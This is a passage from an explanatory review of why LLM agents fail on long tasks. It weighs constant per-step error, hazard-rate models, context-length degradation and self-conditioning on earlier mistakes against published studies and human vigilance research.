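The 2024 analysis found field evidence on detection from only two other kinds of job, radar operation and baggage screening. A wartime report found that radar operators began to miss submarines after 30 minutes and aircraft after 45, but it gives few details of its methods. In a later study, researchers mixed simulated targets into live air traffic data and saw no decline among 16 radar operators. At an international airport, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as colleagues who kept to the usual 20 minutes, but performance fell over time when bags came through quickly.

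The laboratory decrement is hard to find in real detection work, and rare signals alone don't seem to be enough to cause it. About one woman in 100 in the English data had a cancer that readers found or that appeared within three years, which is close to the rate of double jumps on Mackworth's clock. But a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, and readers choose their own pace and breaks, which Mackworth's observers couldn't do. The high stakes may also help prevent a decline. The field studies did find a decline in the wartime radar watch and the busy baggage line, where people had the least control over the pace.

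## The view that agents do not decline and their errors only add up

Mammogram readers found cancers about as well late in a session as early on, and agents might not decline either. On this view, an agent is as likely to make an error at its first step as at its last, and long tasks fail more often only because they contain more steps.

A person with perfectly steady attention would show the same pattern. Suppose an observer at Mackworth's clock always has a 90 percent chance of catching each double jump. With 12 jumps in 20 minutes, the observer has a 28 percent chance of catching them all. With 24 jumps in 40 minutes, the chance falls to 8 percent. This is not a vigilance decrement, because the observer is as likely to catch the last jump as the first. But tests of agents often record only whether the whole task succeeded, which is like recording only whether the observer caught every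 jump.

### A constant chance of error

Let $p$ be the chance that an agent gets a step right. Suppose that $p$ never changes, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is then $p \times p$, and the chance of getting $t$ steps right is

$$S(t) = p^t$$

To find the length at which success falls to some level $s$, set $p^t = s$ and take logarithms of both sides:

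$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If $p$ is 0.99, the chance of success falls to 50 percent after 69 steps. If $p$ is 0.999, it takes 693 steps. Making errors ten times rarer therefore lets the agent work about ten times as long. The value of $p$ depends on more than the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that the same model can complete longer tasks when better software runs it.

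Only an agent whose error rate rises as it works has anything like a vigilance decrement. Suppose such an agent has an error rate of 1 percent at the first step, and the rate rises by 0.02 percentage points with each step, reaching 2.36 percent at step 69. Its chance of completing all 69 steps without an error is about 31 percent, compared with 50 percent for the steady agent.

No one could tell from a 31 percent success rate on 69-step runs alone that the agent was declining, because a constant error rate of 1.7 percent per step would give the same result. The two explanations predict different success rates for runs of other lengths. Over 138 steps, an agent with the constant error rate would succeed about 10 percent of the time, and the declining agent less than 4 percent.

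*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats the formula as only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and errors may not be independent. For example, if all the errors fell in the same 1 percent of runs, average accuracy per step could still be 99 percent, but 99 percent of hundred-step runs would succeed rather than the 37 percent the formula predicts.

Agents can recover from mistakes, but how often they do depends on the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs. The figure was 72 percent in software engineering, where failed tests and error messages expose mistakes, and 19 percent in computer use.

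### Errors that later steps inherit

A constant error rate can look like a decline if later steps inherit earlier errors. Suppose an agent keeps a running total and has a 1 percent chance of adding wrongly at each step. After one bad addition, every later total will be wrong unless a second error cancels the first. If researchers score the totals, accuracy will be 99 percent at step 1, about 82 percent at step 20 and about 37 percent at step 100, even though the agent adds just as well throughout.

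Judging each step by the state the agent started it from can help separate decline from accumulated error. Sinha and colleagues did this, and accuracy still fell. This is harder in ordinary work, where an agent that has misdiagnosed a bug may make ten edits that would be sensible if the diagnosis were right.

Rahman and colleagues used steps that people had labelled correct or incorrect. A step counted as incorrect if it was a bad decision given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any solution. After a correct step, the next one was incorrect 3.0 percent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 percent in computer use. After an incorrect step, the rates were 40.4 and 58.1 percent.

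An AI judge then sorted the mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. Fresh mistakes made up 58 percent of the total in the first third of a run and 39 percent in the last third. Counting every wrong step would therefore exaggerate how often agents make fresh mistakes late in a run. But these shares don't show whether fresh mistakes became rarer or more common, because their number would have stayed the same if the total had risen by about half.

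Errors can cluster like this without causing a long decline. Suppose a software engineering agent always had a 3.0 percent chance of error after a correct step and a 40.4 percent chance after an incorrect one. The share of wrong steps would rise from 3.0 percent to about 4.8 percent, with nearly all of the increase in the first four steps, and then stay level. This kind of clustering would not explain a rise that continued for a hundred steps.

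Errors may also cluster partly because some tasks are difficult, and an agent makes many errors on them whether or not one leads to the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises this possibility and gives an example where it could apply. When GPT-4 edited code with the tool SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Inherited errors could also help explain why accuracy per step fell in Mittal's study, even though a constant rate best fit overall success in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

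### The half-life of an agent

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case for a constant error rate. METR, a research organisation, had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and compared their success with the time people needed for the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would take. Its success then decays like a radioactive substance:

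$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $h$ is the agent's half-life, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. If the task is twice as long, you square the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, although it is no worse on Tuesday.

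Ord's model has several strengths. It uses only one number per agent, whereas METR's own curve uses two, and by Ord's informal comparison it fit about as well. It doesn't depend on how a task is divided into steps, because an hour of work carries the same risk as six ten-minute pieces. It also predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, should be 32 percent of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated a half-life of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts a horizon of 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

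The model implies that an agent that has worked for five hours without failing is no more likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. Ord claimed only that this was roughly true of METR's tasks. He noticed that people didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them about a 6 percent chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time.

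In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a curve that lets the risk change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets the shape. If $\kappa$ is 1, the risk per minute is constant, as in Ord's model. The risk rises with time if $\kappa$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. The strongest models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. Taken literally, this means that agents become less likely to fail in any given minute as a task goes on, which is the opposite of what fatigue would cause.

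Ord changed his mind within weeks, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he found it convincing that every model had a value below 1. But Hamilton had warned that the longer tasks in METR's data also tend to be harder, and that METR's curve fits about as well as the new one. Each run also records only a pass or fail on one task, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones rather than following agents through their work.

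### When tasks differ in difficulty

Ord had already pointed out, in a footnote to his first paper, that mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant risk of failure look like a falling one. Hard tasks account for most of the early failures, so the remaining runs are increasingly on easy tasks.

This can even hide a real decline. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and its error rate on every task doubles over the first 50 steps.

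| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error at step 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 2.75% |
| Runs with no error in the first 50 steps | 69% | 2% | 35% |
| Chance of error at step 51, in runs with none so far | 1% | 10% | 1.3% |

The agent gets worse on both kinds of task, but the combined error rate falls by more than half because 97 percent of the runs still free of errors at step 51 are on easy tasks.

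Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows mathematically that the curves Hamilton and METR fitted don't establish that risk falls during a task. With the right mixture of task difficulties, a risk that rises within each task can produce exactly the same curves, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show whether risk rises or falls.

Running the same task more than once helps show how much an agent's success depends on the task and how much on luck. Zhao cites a finding that all of an agent's runs at a given METR task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Success therefore depends heavily on which task the agent gets, and less on luck during the run than a single half-life would suggest.

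Zhao uses this agreement between runs to test whether the risk changes during a task. Suppose each task has its own constant risk per minute. Passing a 30-minute task twice exposes the agent to 60 minutes of risk, so it should be as likely as passing a 60-minute task once. If the risk rises during a task, the agent is more likely to fail in the second half of the 60-minute task than in a second attempt at the 30-minute one, so passing the short task twice should be more likely than passing the long one once.

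For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the typical estimate was that passing a task twice was about as likely as passing one 1.3 times as long. This suggests a rising risk, and the confidence interval excluded a constant risk for all five, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. In the newer data, Zhao could make the same comparison for five of the strongest models, and three again showed a rising risk with an interval that excluded a constant one. But when Zhao used all the runs and kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models did. None of the main analyses found clear evidence of a falling risk for any model.

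The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a short task is like the first part of a longer one. The results would look the same if agents had a steady error rate but the tasks' difficulty for them grew faster than the time people take to do them. So Ord's second conclusion is no longer supported, but a rise in risk during tasks remains unproven.

Other comparisons between short and long tasks have the same weakness. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks, giving partial credit for incomplete work. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take people up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take two hours or more. In document processing, it hardly changed (0.74 and 0.71). The short software tasks included fixing a single function, while the longest included converting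 a program to a newer version of its programming language, so the tasks differed in kind as well as length. Khanal and colleagues also warn that the time a task takes people can differ greatly from the number of steps an agent needs.

Work can also become harder within a single run. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to copy a code, add two numbers and update a counter, or report that the code had appeared before. The chance of a first error in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second.

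Much of this rise came from the design, because a code can't repeat after a gap of 300 steps until at least 300 steps have passed. For gaps of 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it reported new codes as repeats more often, once in 3,860 chances in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second. The longer gaps can't explain these false alarms, though the growing number of codes to confuse might. People, by contrast, usually raise fewer false alarms as a long watch goes on.

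The rest of the ledger task gives the constant-error view some of its most direct support. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37 and 0.49 percent in every part of the run. Serval doesn't claim that this rate was constant, since the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the second half to a rate 2.3 times that of the first.

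### Collapse on repetitive tasks

Repetitive tasks avoid many of these problems because researchers can make them longer without changing the kind of work. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5, on such tasks without tools. In one task, the model replaced each letter in a string with the next letter of a fixed alphabet. In another, it added two long numbers. In the third, it combined two strings of symbols using a small multiplication table from quantum physics. Hou and colleagues usually tested 100 problems at each length, with ten in each prompt, and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right.

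They obtained 19 curves of success against length, each for one model on one version of a task. A constant error rate fit all 19 far worse than curves that allow a sudden collapse. Success stayed high for short strings and then dropped steeply, reaching 50 percent at lengths that ranged from 7 to 344 depending on the model and task. Hou and colleagues summarised the results with

$$S(N) = e^{-\beta(N)\,N}, \qquad \beta(N) = \beta_0\,\alpha^{N-1}$$

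where $N$ is the length of the problem, $\beta(N)$ is the error rate per position, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which that rate grows with each added position. A constant rate would make $\alpha$ equal to 1. The fitted values were between 1.003 and 1.10, which is enough to cause a collapse over dozens or hundreds of positions. Other curves with a similar shape fit about as well, so the exact formula isn't important.

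Neither of the scoring problems described earlier can easily explain this result. Inherited errors don't affect the score, because an answer fails at its first error. Mixing easy and hard problems would make success fall more slowly than a constant rate predicts, but here it fell faster.

Splitting the problems gave further evidence against a constant error rate. When Hou and colleagues split the quantum problems in two, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time rose from about 80 positions to 136. With three parts it rose to 155. If the error rate were constant, splitting wouldn't help, because a 100-position problem done as two halves would have the same chance of success, $p^{50} \times p^{50} = p^{100}$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each position right.

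Hou and colleagues have good evidence against a constant error rate on these tasks, but they haven't shown that models get worse over the course of an answer. The fitted rate $\beta(N)$ depends on the total length of the problem, and the formula applies the same rate to every letter. A model might do worse on a 200-letter string from the first letter, perhaps because it uses a long input less well or takes shortcuts when it has a lot to write. Whole-answer scores can't distinguish this from a decline that starts halfway through. Mackworth compared early and late signals within the same watch. A similar test here would compare the first 50 letters of a 200-letter answer with the last 50.

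## The view that a longer context weakens the model

If a model uses long inputs less well than short ones, an agent running on it could get worse during a run, because its context grows with every step. Each step would then be a little worse than the last, even in a run without mistakes.

On this view, a longer context weakens the model regardless of how much work it has done. A model that receives 100,000 tokens at its first step should do as badly as one that has built up the same 100,000 tokens over hundreds of steps. Researchers can therefore study the effect without running an agent, by giving a model one long input and asking a question about it.

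### How attention spreads out

To produce a token, a model gathers information from earlier in the text through a process called attention. It computes a score for each earlier token, which reflects how useful that token is at this point. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the information attached to the tokens. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, the weight of that token is

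$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Because the weights must add up to 1, every new token takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one token holds the fact the model needs, and that its score is $D$ higher than the scores of $n$ irrelevant tokens, which are all equal. The relevant token then gets a weight of

$$w = \frac{e^D}{e^D + n}$$

The table shows this weight when $D$ is 8. The last column gives the lead that the relevant token would need to keep a weight of 0.75.

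| Irrelevant tokens ($n$) | Weight of the relevant token if $D = 8$ | $D$ needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

If the relevant token's score leads the others by a fixed amount, the token loses almost all of its weight as the text grows. But a real model repeats this calculation in dozens of layers, each with many attention "heads" that compute their own scores, so one head may find a fact that the others miss. Training can also widen the lead, which only has to grow by about 2.3 each time the text becomes ten times longer to offset the added length. The formula doesn't prevent a model from learning to do that.

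Dilution is therefore a reason to expect trouble with long texts, but it doesn't make trouble inevitable. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026), however, treats a loss of quality as an axiom for every model. Its estimate of a 1 to 2 percent loss per 100,000 tokens comes from about 60 working sessions and has no independent confirmation.

The formula also assumes that all the other tokens are equally irrelevant. If one of them were a near match, with a score only 1 below that of the relevant token, it would take as much weight as about 1,100 irrelevant tokens. A few misleading passages could therefore do more harm than many pages of unrelated text.

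A model's use of information also depends on where it appears in the context. Attention scores depend partly on how far apart two tokens are, and a model trained on few examples of very long distances may handle them badly. In 2024 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used facts at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than facts in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". In an agent's context, the instructions come first and the latest result comes last, so the middle holds what the agent found halfway through the run.

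### Length without distraction

A model might fail on a long text only because it can't find the relevant part. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. In one task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. The others were school maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming tasks. In a separate test, the model had to copy the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure.

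The clearest result came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the multiple-choice questions. With no filler, it copied 97 percent of the problems exactly, and it did just as well with 30,000 tokens of essays in between. But its accuracy in answering them fell from 63 percent to 39 percent with the essays added (guessing among the four options would give 25 percent).

Du and colleagues tested five models and report drops of 13.9 to 85 percent. These figures are actually percentage points, and they match the results for only two of the models, Llama and the similarly small Mistral 7B. The range also omits Llama's drop of 12.3 points on the maths problems. Copying wasn't always perfect at 30,000 tokens, which is close to Mistral's limit of 32,000.

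A model that can copy the evidence when told to may not use it when solving the problem. In at least one case, though, the model clearly had the evidence and still failed. In the problem, x1 was 100, x2 equalled x1 and x3 was x2 + 46. Without filler, the model gave the correct answer, 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

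Du and colleagues changed the filler to find out what caused the decline. They replaced the essays with blank space, then masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it. In another version, they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost in each version with 30,000 tokens of filler.

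| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Blank space between | Masked filler between | Blank space before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | about 96% | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| School maths | about 87% | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Multiple choice | about 63% | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Programming | about 57% | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |

With masked filler, the model attended to the same tokens as in the short version and only the distance between the evidence and the question changed, so dilution can't explain those losses. Distance can't easily explain the losses in the last column, where the evidence and the question were as close together as in the short version. So at least two things seem to go wrong in small models when the text gets longer.

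The masking result calls for caution, since a gap of 30,000 empty positions is unlike anything in a model's training. Llama's scores on the programming tasks fell more with masked filler than with blank space, which suggests that the unfamiliar input caused some of the drop. Du and colleagues link the losses to training that leaves models less prepared for some positions than others. If they are right, better training should reduce the losses.

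The three larger commercial models mostly did better, although Du and colleagues tested them only with blank space and didn't measure their copying. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths, 3 on programming, 1 on multiple choice and none on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on maths. The exception was a Claude model whose accuracy on multiple choice dropped from 82 to about 15 percent. That is worse than guessing, so the model may have failed to give its answers in the required form.

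Du and colleagues also recovered much of the loss. They had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then gave it a new, short prompt with only that evidence and the question. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 36 to 67 percent. The same method raised GPT-4o's score by up to 4 points on an established test of questions about long collections of documents. It also raised Mistral's accuracy from 71 to 76 percent when there was no filler, so a small part of the benefit was unrelated to length.

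The second prompt works as a context reset, because the model solves the problem without the long text. But the method depends on the model copying the right evidence. Du and colleagues did not report the small models' results on the documents test, because those models failed to find the evidence and did worse with the method than without it.

### Near matches and "context rot"

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which covers 18 models, is the best-known evidence that a longer context weakens a model. Chroma benefits if people think long contexts are unreliable, because it sells software that finds relevant passages so that customers don't have to put everything into the context. But it has released its code, so others can check the results.

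In most of the tests, models had to answer a question about a sentence hidden in a long text. They usually found the sentence when its wording was close to the question's. When the wording was less similar, they still did well on short texts but got worse faster as the text grew. This is good evidence that length affects performance, because the sentence and the question stayed the same while only the amount of unrelated text changed.

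Chroma then added near matches to the text. If the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, the text might also include the best writing advice from a college professor. A single near match lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the text. This is roughly what the attention formula predicts. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) supports the point with texts of similar length. Replacing unrelated filler with misleading material in the same format as the evidence lowered a Claude model's score by 11 percentage points, but the effect wasn't statistically clear in the other two models.

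Some of Chroma's results don't fit a simple account of dilution. All 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were shuffled than when they formed coherent essays, although the number of tokens was the same. Chroma also tried 11 positions for the hidden sentence and saw no notable difference, so the "lost in the middle" effect doesn't appear in every task. Chroma doesn't offer a mechanism for any of these results.

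A more realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Models answered much better from about 300 tokens of relevant extracts than from the full history of about 113,000 tokens. The gap was largest for Claude models, mainly because they often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give two dates that were in it. Declining to answer could reflect a stricter criterion for answering as well as a loss of sensitivity.

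In Chroma's last test, models had to copy a string of up to 10,000 words, all identical except one. Accuracy fell as the string got longer. At around 5,000 words, the small model Qwen3-8B sometimes stopped copying and wrote about needing to "take a break" and perhaps going to the beach.

Other models broke down in ways that don't resemble tiredness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, produced strings of "le-le-le" and what looked like part of a news address about Orange County. A model may write about taking a break because such sentences are common in the human writing it learned from. The copying test is also a poor measure of the effect of length alone, because a longer input required a longer output, and the model had to keep its place among thousands of identical words.

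### Models with million-token contexts

Many newer models accept a million tokens, and the best of them lose less performance as the input grows than the models in these earlier studies did. The broadest measurements are in *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. On average, a model's overall score for lengths up to 1 million tokens was 24.3 percent lower than its overall score for lengths up to 128,000. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 8.5 percent, and largest for a version of GLM-4.7 without step-by-step reasoning, at 60.5 percent.

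These percentages don't give the loss at exactly a million tokens, because each score averages over a range of lengths. One of the three parts of the score is also the same in both, which makes the loss look smaller. For models that can't take a million tokens, the loss looks larger because the software cut text from the middle of their inputs, so some of their errors came from missing information.

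The losses depended so heavily on the task that a single rate of decline per token wouldn't describe them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding specific items fell from 85 to 50 when Huang and colleagues included the longest inputs. But it scored 98 out of 100 over the full range of input lengths when the task was to learn to classify things from labelled examples in its prompt. Longer inputs in that task contain more examples, which can help.

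One common retrieval test hides eight similar items in a very long conversation and asks for a particular one. Websites that compile scores show large improvements on it, though their figures are second-hand. Aigazine gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 92 percent at 256,000 tokens and 76 to 78 percent at a million. Between 512,000 and a million tokens, CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at 74 percent, double GPT-5.4's 37 percent, but Claude Opus 4.7 at only 32 percent, far below its predecessor. AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* (2026) listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 98 percent in October 2026. If that figure is right, dilution isn't an unavoidable limit on this kind of search at such lengths.

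Length seems to do more harm when the task is harder, as when a model must reason about an item rather than just find it. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did quite well on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more, but much worse once the questions became harder. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), models had to answer yes-or-no questions by chaining logical steps. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 steps and then declined, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was close to chance by 22. All the inputs were well within the models' limits. But problems with more steps also had longer texts, so the results don't show how much of the decline was due to length.

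Many models still have trouble with shorter texts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models, many of them open, at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, and all but one model got worse. Much of the loss came from invented answers. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, made up facts about things that weren't in the documents 3 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12 percent at 128,000. Those errors resemble false alarms, which also became more common in Serval's ledger task.

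### When a shorter context made agents worse

If a long context were the main reason that agents decline, keeping it short should help. Mittal found the opposite in a study of nine models and 10,664 runs. Three of its four tasks gave the model a series of operations, such as deposits and withdrawals on several accounts, then asked for the final result. Mittal presented the same operations in three ways:

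- In the natural version, they arrived one per turn and the full history stayed in the context.
- In the compressed version, they also arrived one per turn, but the model kept only recent history and a carried-over record of the current state.
- In the padded version, they all arrived in a single message.

Mittal measured how much the log-odds of success changed each time the number of operations doubled. In the natural version, which kept the full history, they fell by 0.44 per doubling, which multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. In the compressed version, which shortened the history, they fell by 0.69, which multiplied the odds by about 0.50. At these rates, a model that succeeded 90 percent of the time with two operations would succeed about 61 percent of the time with 32 operations and the full history, but only about 36 percent with the shortened history.

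The padded version started lower and declined at about the same rate as the natural one (-0.40). Mittal concluded that agents fail because they must carry out many dependent steps, not because they must read a long context.

That conclusion doesn't fully explain the result. The natural and compressed versions had the same number of steps, so if only steps mattered, success should have declined equally fast in both. It declined faster in the compressed version, which suggests that compression removed something the model needed. In the accounts task, a model with the full history could correct a wrong balance by going back to the original deposits and withdrawals, but a model with only the carried-over balance may be unable to. Mittal accepts that shortening the context removes the agent's own earlier reasoning.

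The experiment also provides little evidence about very long contexts. The runs had at most 32 operations. Mittal gives no token counts, but such short instructions and replies probably add up to a few thousand tokens. The models included Llama 3.2 1B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and were mostly small and all old by late 2026.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and says that, under the constant-error formula, this predicts 42 percent success on tasks of eight steps. But $0.61^8$ is about 2 percent, and 42 percent would require a reliability of about 0.90 per step. The paper also predicts 24 percent success at a hundred steps, which would require about 0.986, so no single value fits both predictions. Mittal may have averaged the predictions for many models and tasks, which would be reasonable but isn't the calculation the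 paper describes. A few combinations of model and task with near-perfect reliability would keep such an average high on long tasks.

The fourth task, in which the agent followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link, has a similar problem. According to the text, eight of the nine models were at or near perfect on chains of two links, but the results show only seven. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 20 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 1B never did. The results still clearly show a steep drop on longer chains for the stronger models. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, was perfect up to four links but succeeded only 13 percent of the time with sixteen.

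This study also doesn't provide good evidence that agents get worse within a run. Mittal doesn't say how single steps were scored, so the fall in accuracy per step from 0.58 to 0.44 may come from errors carried over from earlier steps. Mittal also found that 21 percent of runs contained an output the software couldn't read as a valid action, and that this happened more often in longer runs. The increase could reflect a real decline in following instructions, but a longer run also has more chances to include at least one such output.

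### Shortening the context with stronger models

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol to test a better way to shorten the context. When the context reached a set length, the model wrote a summary of its progress. The software then started a new conversation with only the original task and the summary. In the most extreme version, this happened after every action.

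Across six sets of tasks that require many actions, regular summaries changed Opus 4.5's success rate by between -3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, depending on the task and the length limit. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the range was -3.3 to +4.4. The table gives the success rates for two of the sets, software bugs and command-line tasks.

| Model and tasks | Full history | Best length limit | Summary after every action |
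|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, software bugs | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.5, command line | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, software bugs | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, command line | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

The middle column makes the results look better than they should, because it shows the best of four limits for each row. There were also only 89 command-line tasks, so Opus 4.5's gain from 47.2 to 52.8 percent amounts to five more tasks. Still, these results show nothing like the harm that Mittal found. Stronger models can apparently write summaries that keep most of what they need, although this won't work for every task. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records coin tosses and must later report a particular one. A summary of fixed length will eventually leave some tosses out.

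The small changes are also some evidence against the view that long contexts cause agents to decline. If they did so on these tasks, clearing the context after every action should have improved success a lot. But many of the contexts weren't long. In the runs with full history on these two sets of tasks, the median peak length was between 17,000 and 32,000 tokens, although a few runs reached 130,000 or more. Clearing the context could have helped in those few runs without changing the overall average much.

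Other studies of agents also find small or mixed effects. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) varied how much of a chemistry simulator's raw output could go into an agent's context. On 37 questions with long outputs, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 64.9 to 59.5 percent with a higher limit, while GPT-5.1's rose from 35.1 to 43.2 percent. These differences amount to two and three questions, too few to show an effect either way.

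The content of an agent's context may matter more than its length. Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *CORVUS* that 26 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads while programming were of files it had already read. Each read added another copy to the context, and the older copies became outdated when the file changed. Agents then sometimes tried to edit text that no longer existed. An outdated copy is almost identical to the current one, so it is the kind of near match that should attract the model's attention.

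Zheng and colleagues replaced these copies with one version of each file that the software kept up to date. This shortened the final prompts by 15 to 32 percent and cut the number of steps by up to 37 percent, but the agents solved about as many tasks as before. So the old copies wasted effort but caused few extra failures, at least on these tasks.

A shorter context made much more difference when the task came with a very long document. Belcak and colleagues compared models that received the whole document with agents that opened parts of it as needed. Opus 4.5 gained up to 40 percentage points from reading in parts, but many documents exceeded its 200,000-token limit. GPT 5.6 Sol, which accepts about a million tokens, gained up to 31 points. Some of that gain may have come from the tools, since a search command can find a name in a long file without the model reading the rest.

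## The view that agents are misled by their own earlier errors

An agent's context also contains its own mistakes, and these may lead to more mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. On this view, an agent gets worse during a run because mistakes build up in its context. If the context stayed free of mistakes, the agent would do as well at step 200 as at step 2, apart from any effect of length.

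### Why a bad record might produce more errors

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. In such text, the quality of the first half is a good guide to the quality of the second. If a student's maths homework starts with several mistakes, it will probably contain more, so a model that predicts homework well must assign a higher probability to further mistakes. When the same model runs as an agent, it continues a record of its own work, so errors in that record may make further errors more likely. Later training favours correct answers, but it may not remove this tendency.

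A simple example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 95 percent of the writers in the training text are careful and get 1 percent of steps wrong, while the other 5 percent are careless and get 20 percent wrong. The model reads ten steps, of which $k$ are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is careless is

$$q = \frac{0.05 \times 0.2^k \times 0.8^{10-k}}{0.05 \times 0.2^k \times 0.8^{10-k} + 0.95 \times 0.01^k \times 0.99^{10-k}}$$

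and the chance that the next step is wrong is $0.2q + 0.01(1-q)$.

| Errors in the ten steps | Probability that the writer is careless | Chance that the next step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 79% | 16% |
| 3 | 99% | 20% |

Real models need not calculate anything like this, but if they behave roughly this way, one error will do little harm and two or three could do a lot. A record without errors should do no harm, however long it is. The model in the example predicts an error 2 percent of the time before it reads anything, and reading ten correct steps makes it more accurate.

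### Rewriting the history

Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running-sum task. They gave the models a dictionary containing the knowledge and a word each turn as the next step of the plan, both of which an agent would normally have to work out for itself. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn. Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the individual operations didn't cause the decline. They got worse when they also had to keep a running total.

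To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the invented answers were correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from the longer context. If accuracy fell further as they added errors, the errors caused the further drop, since the context length hadn't changed.

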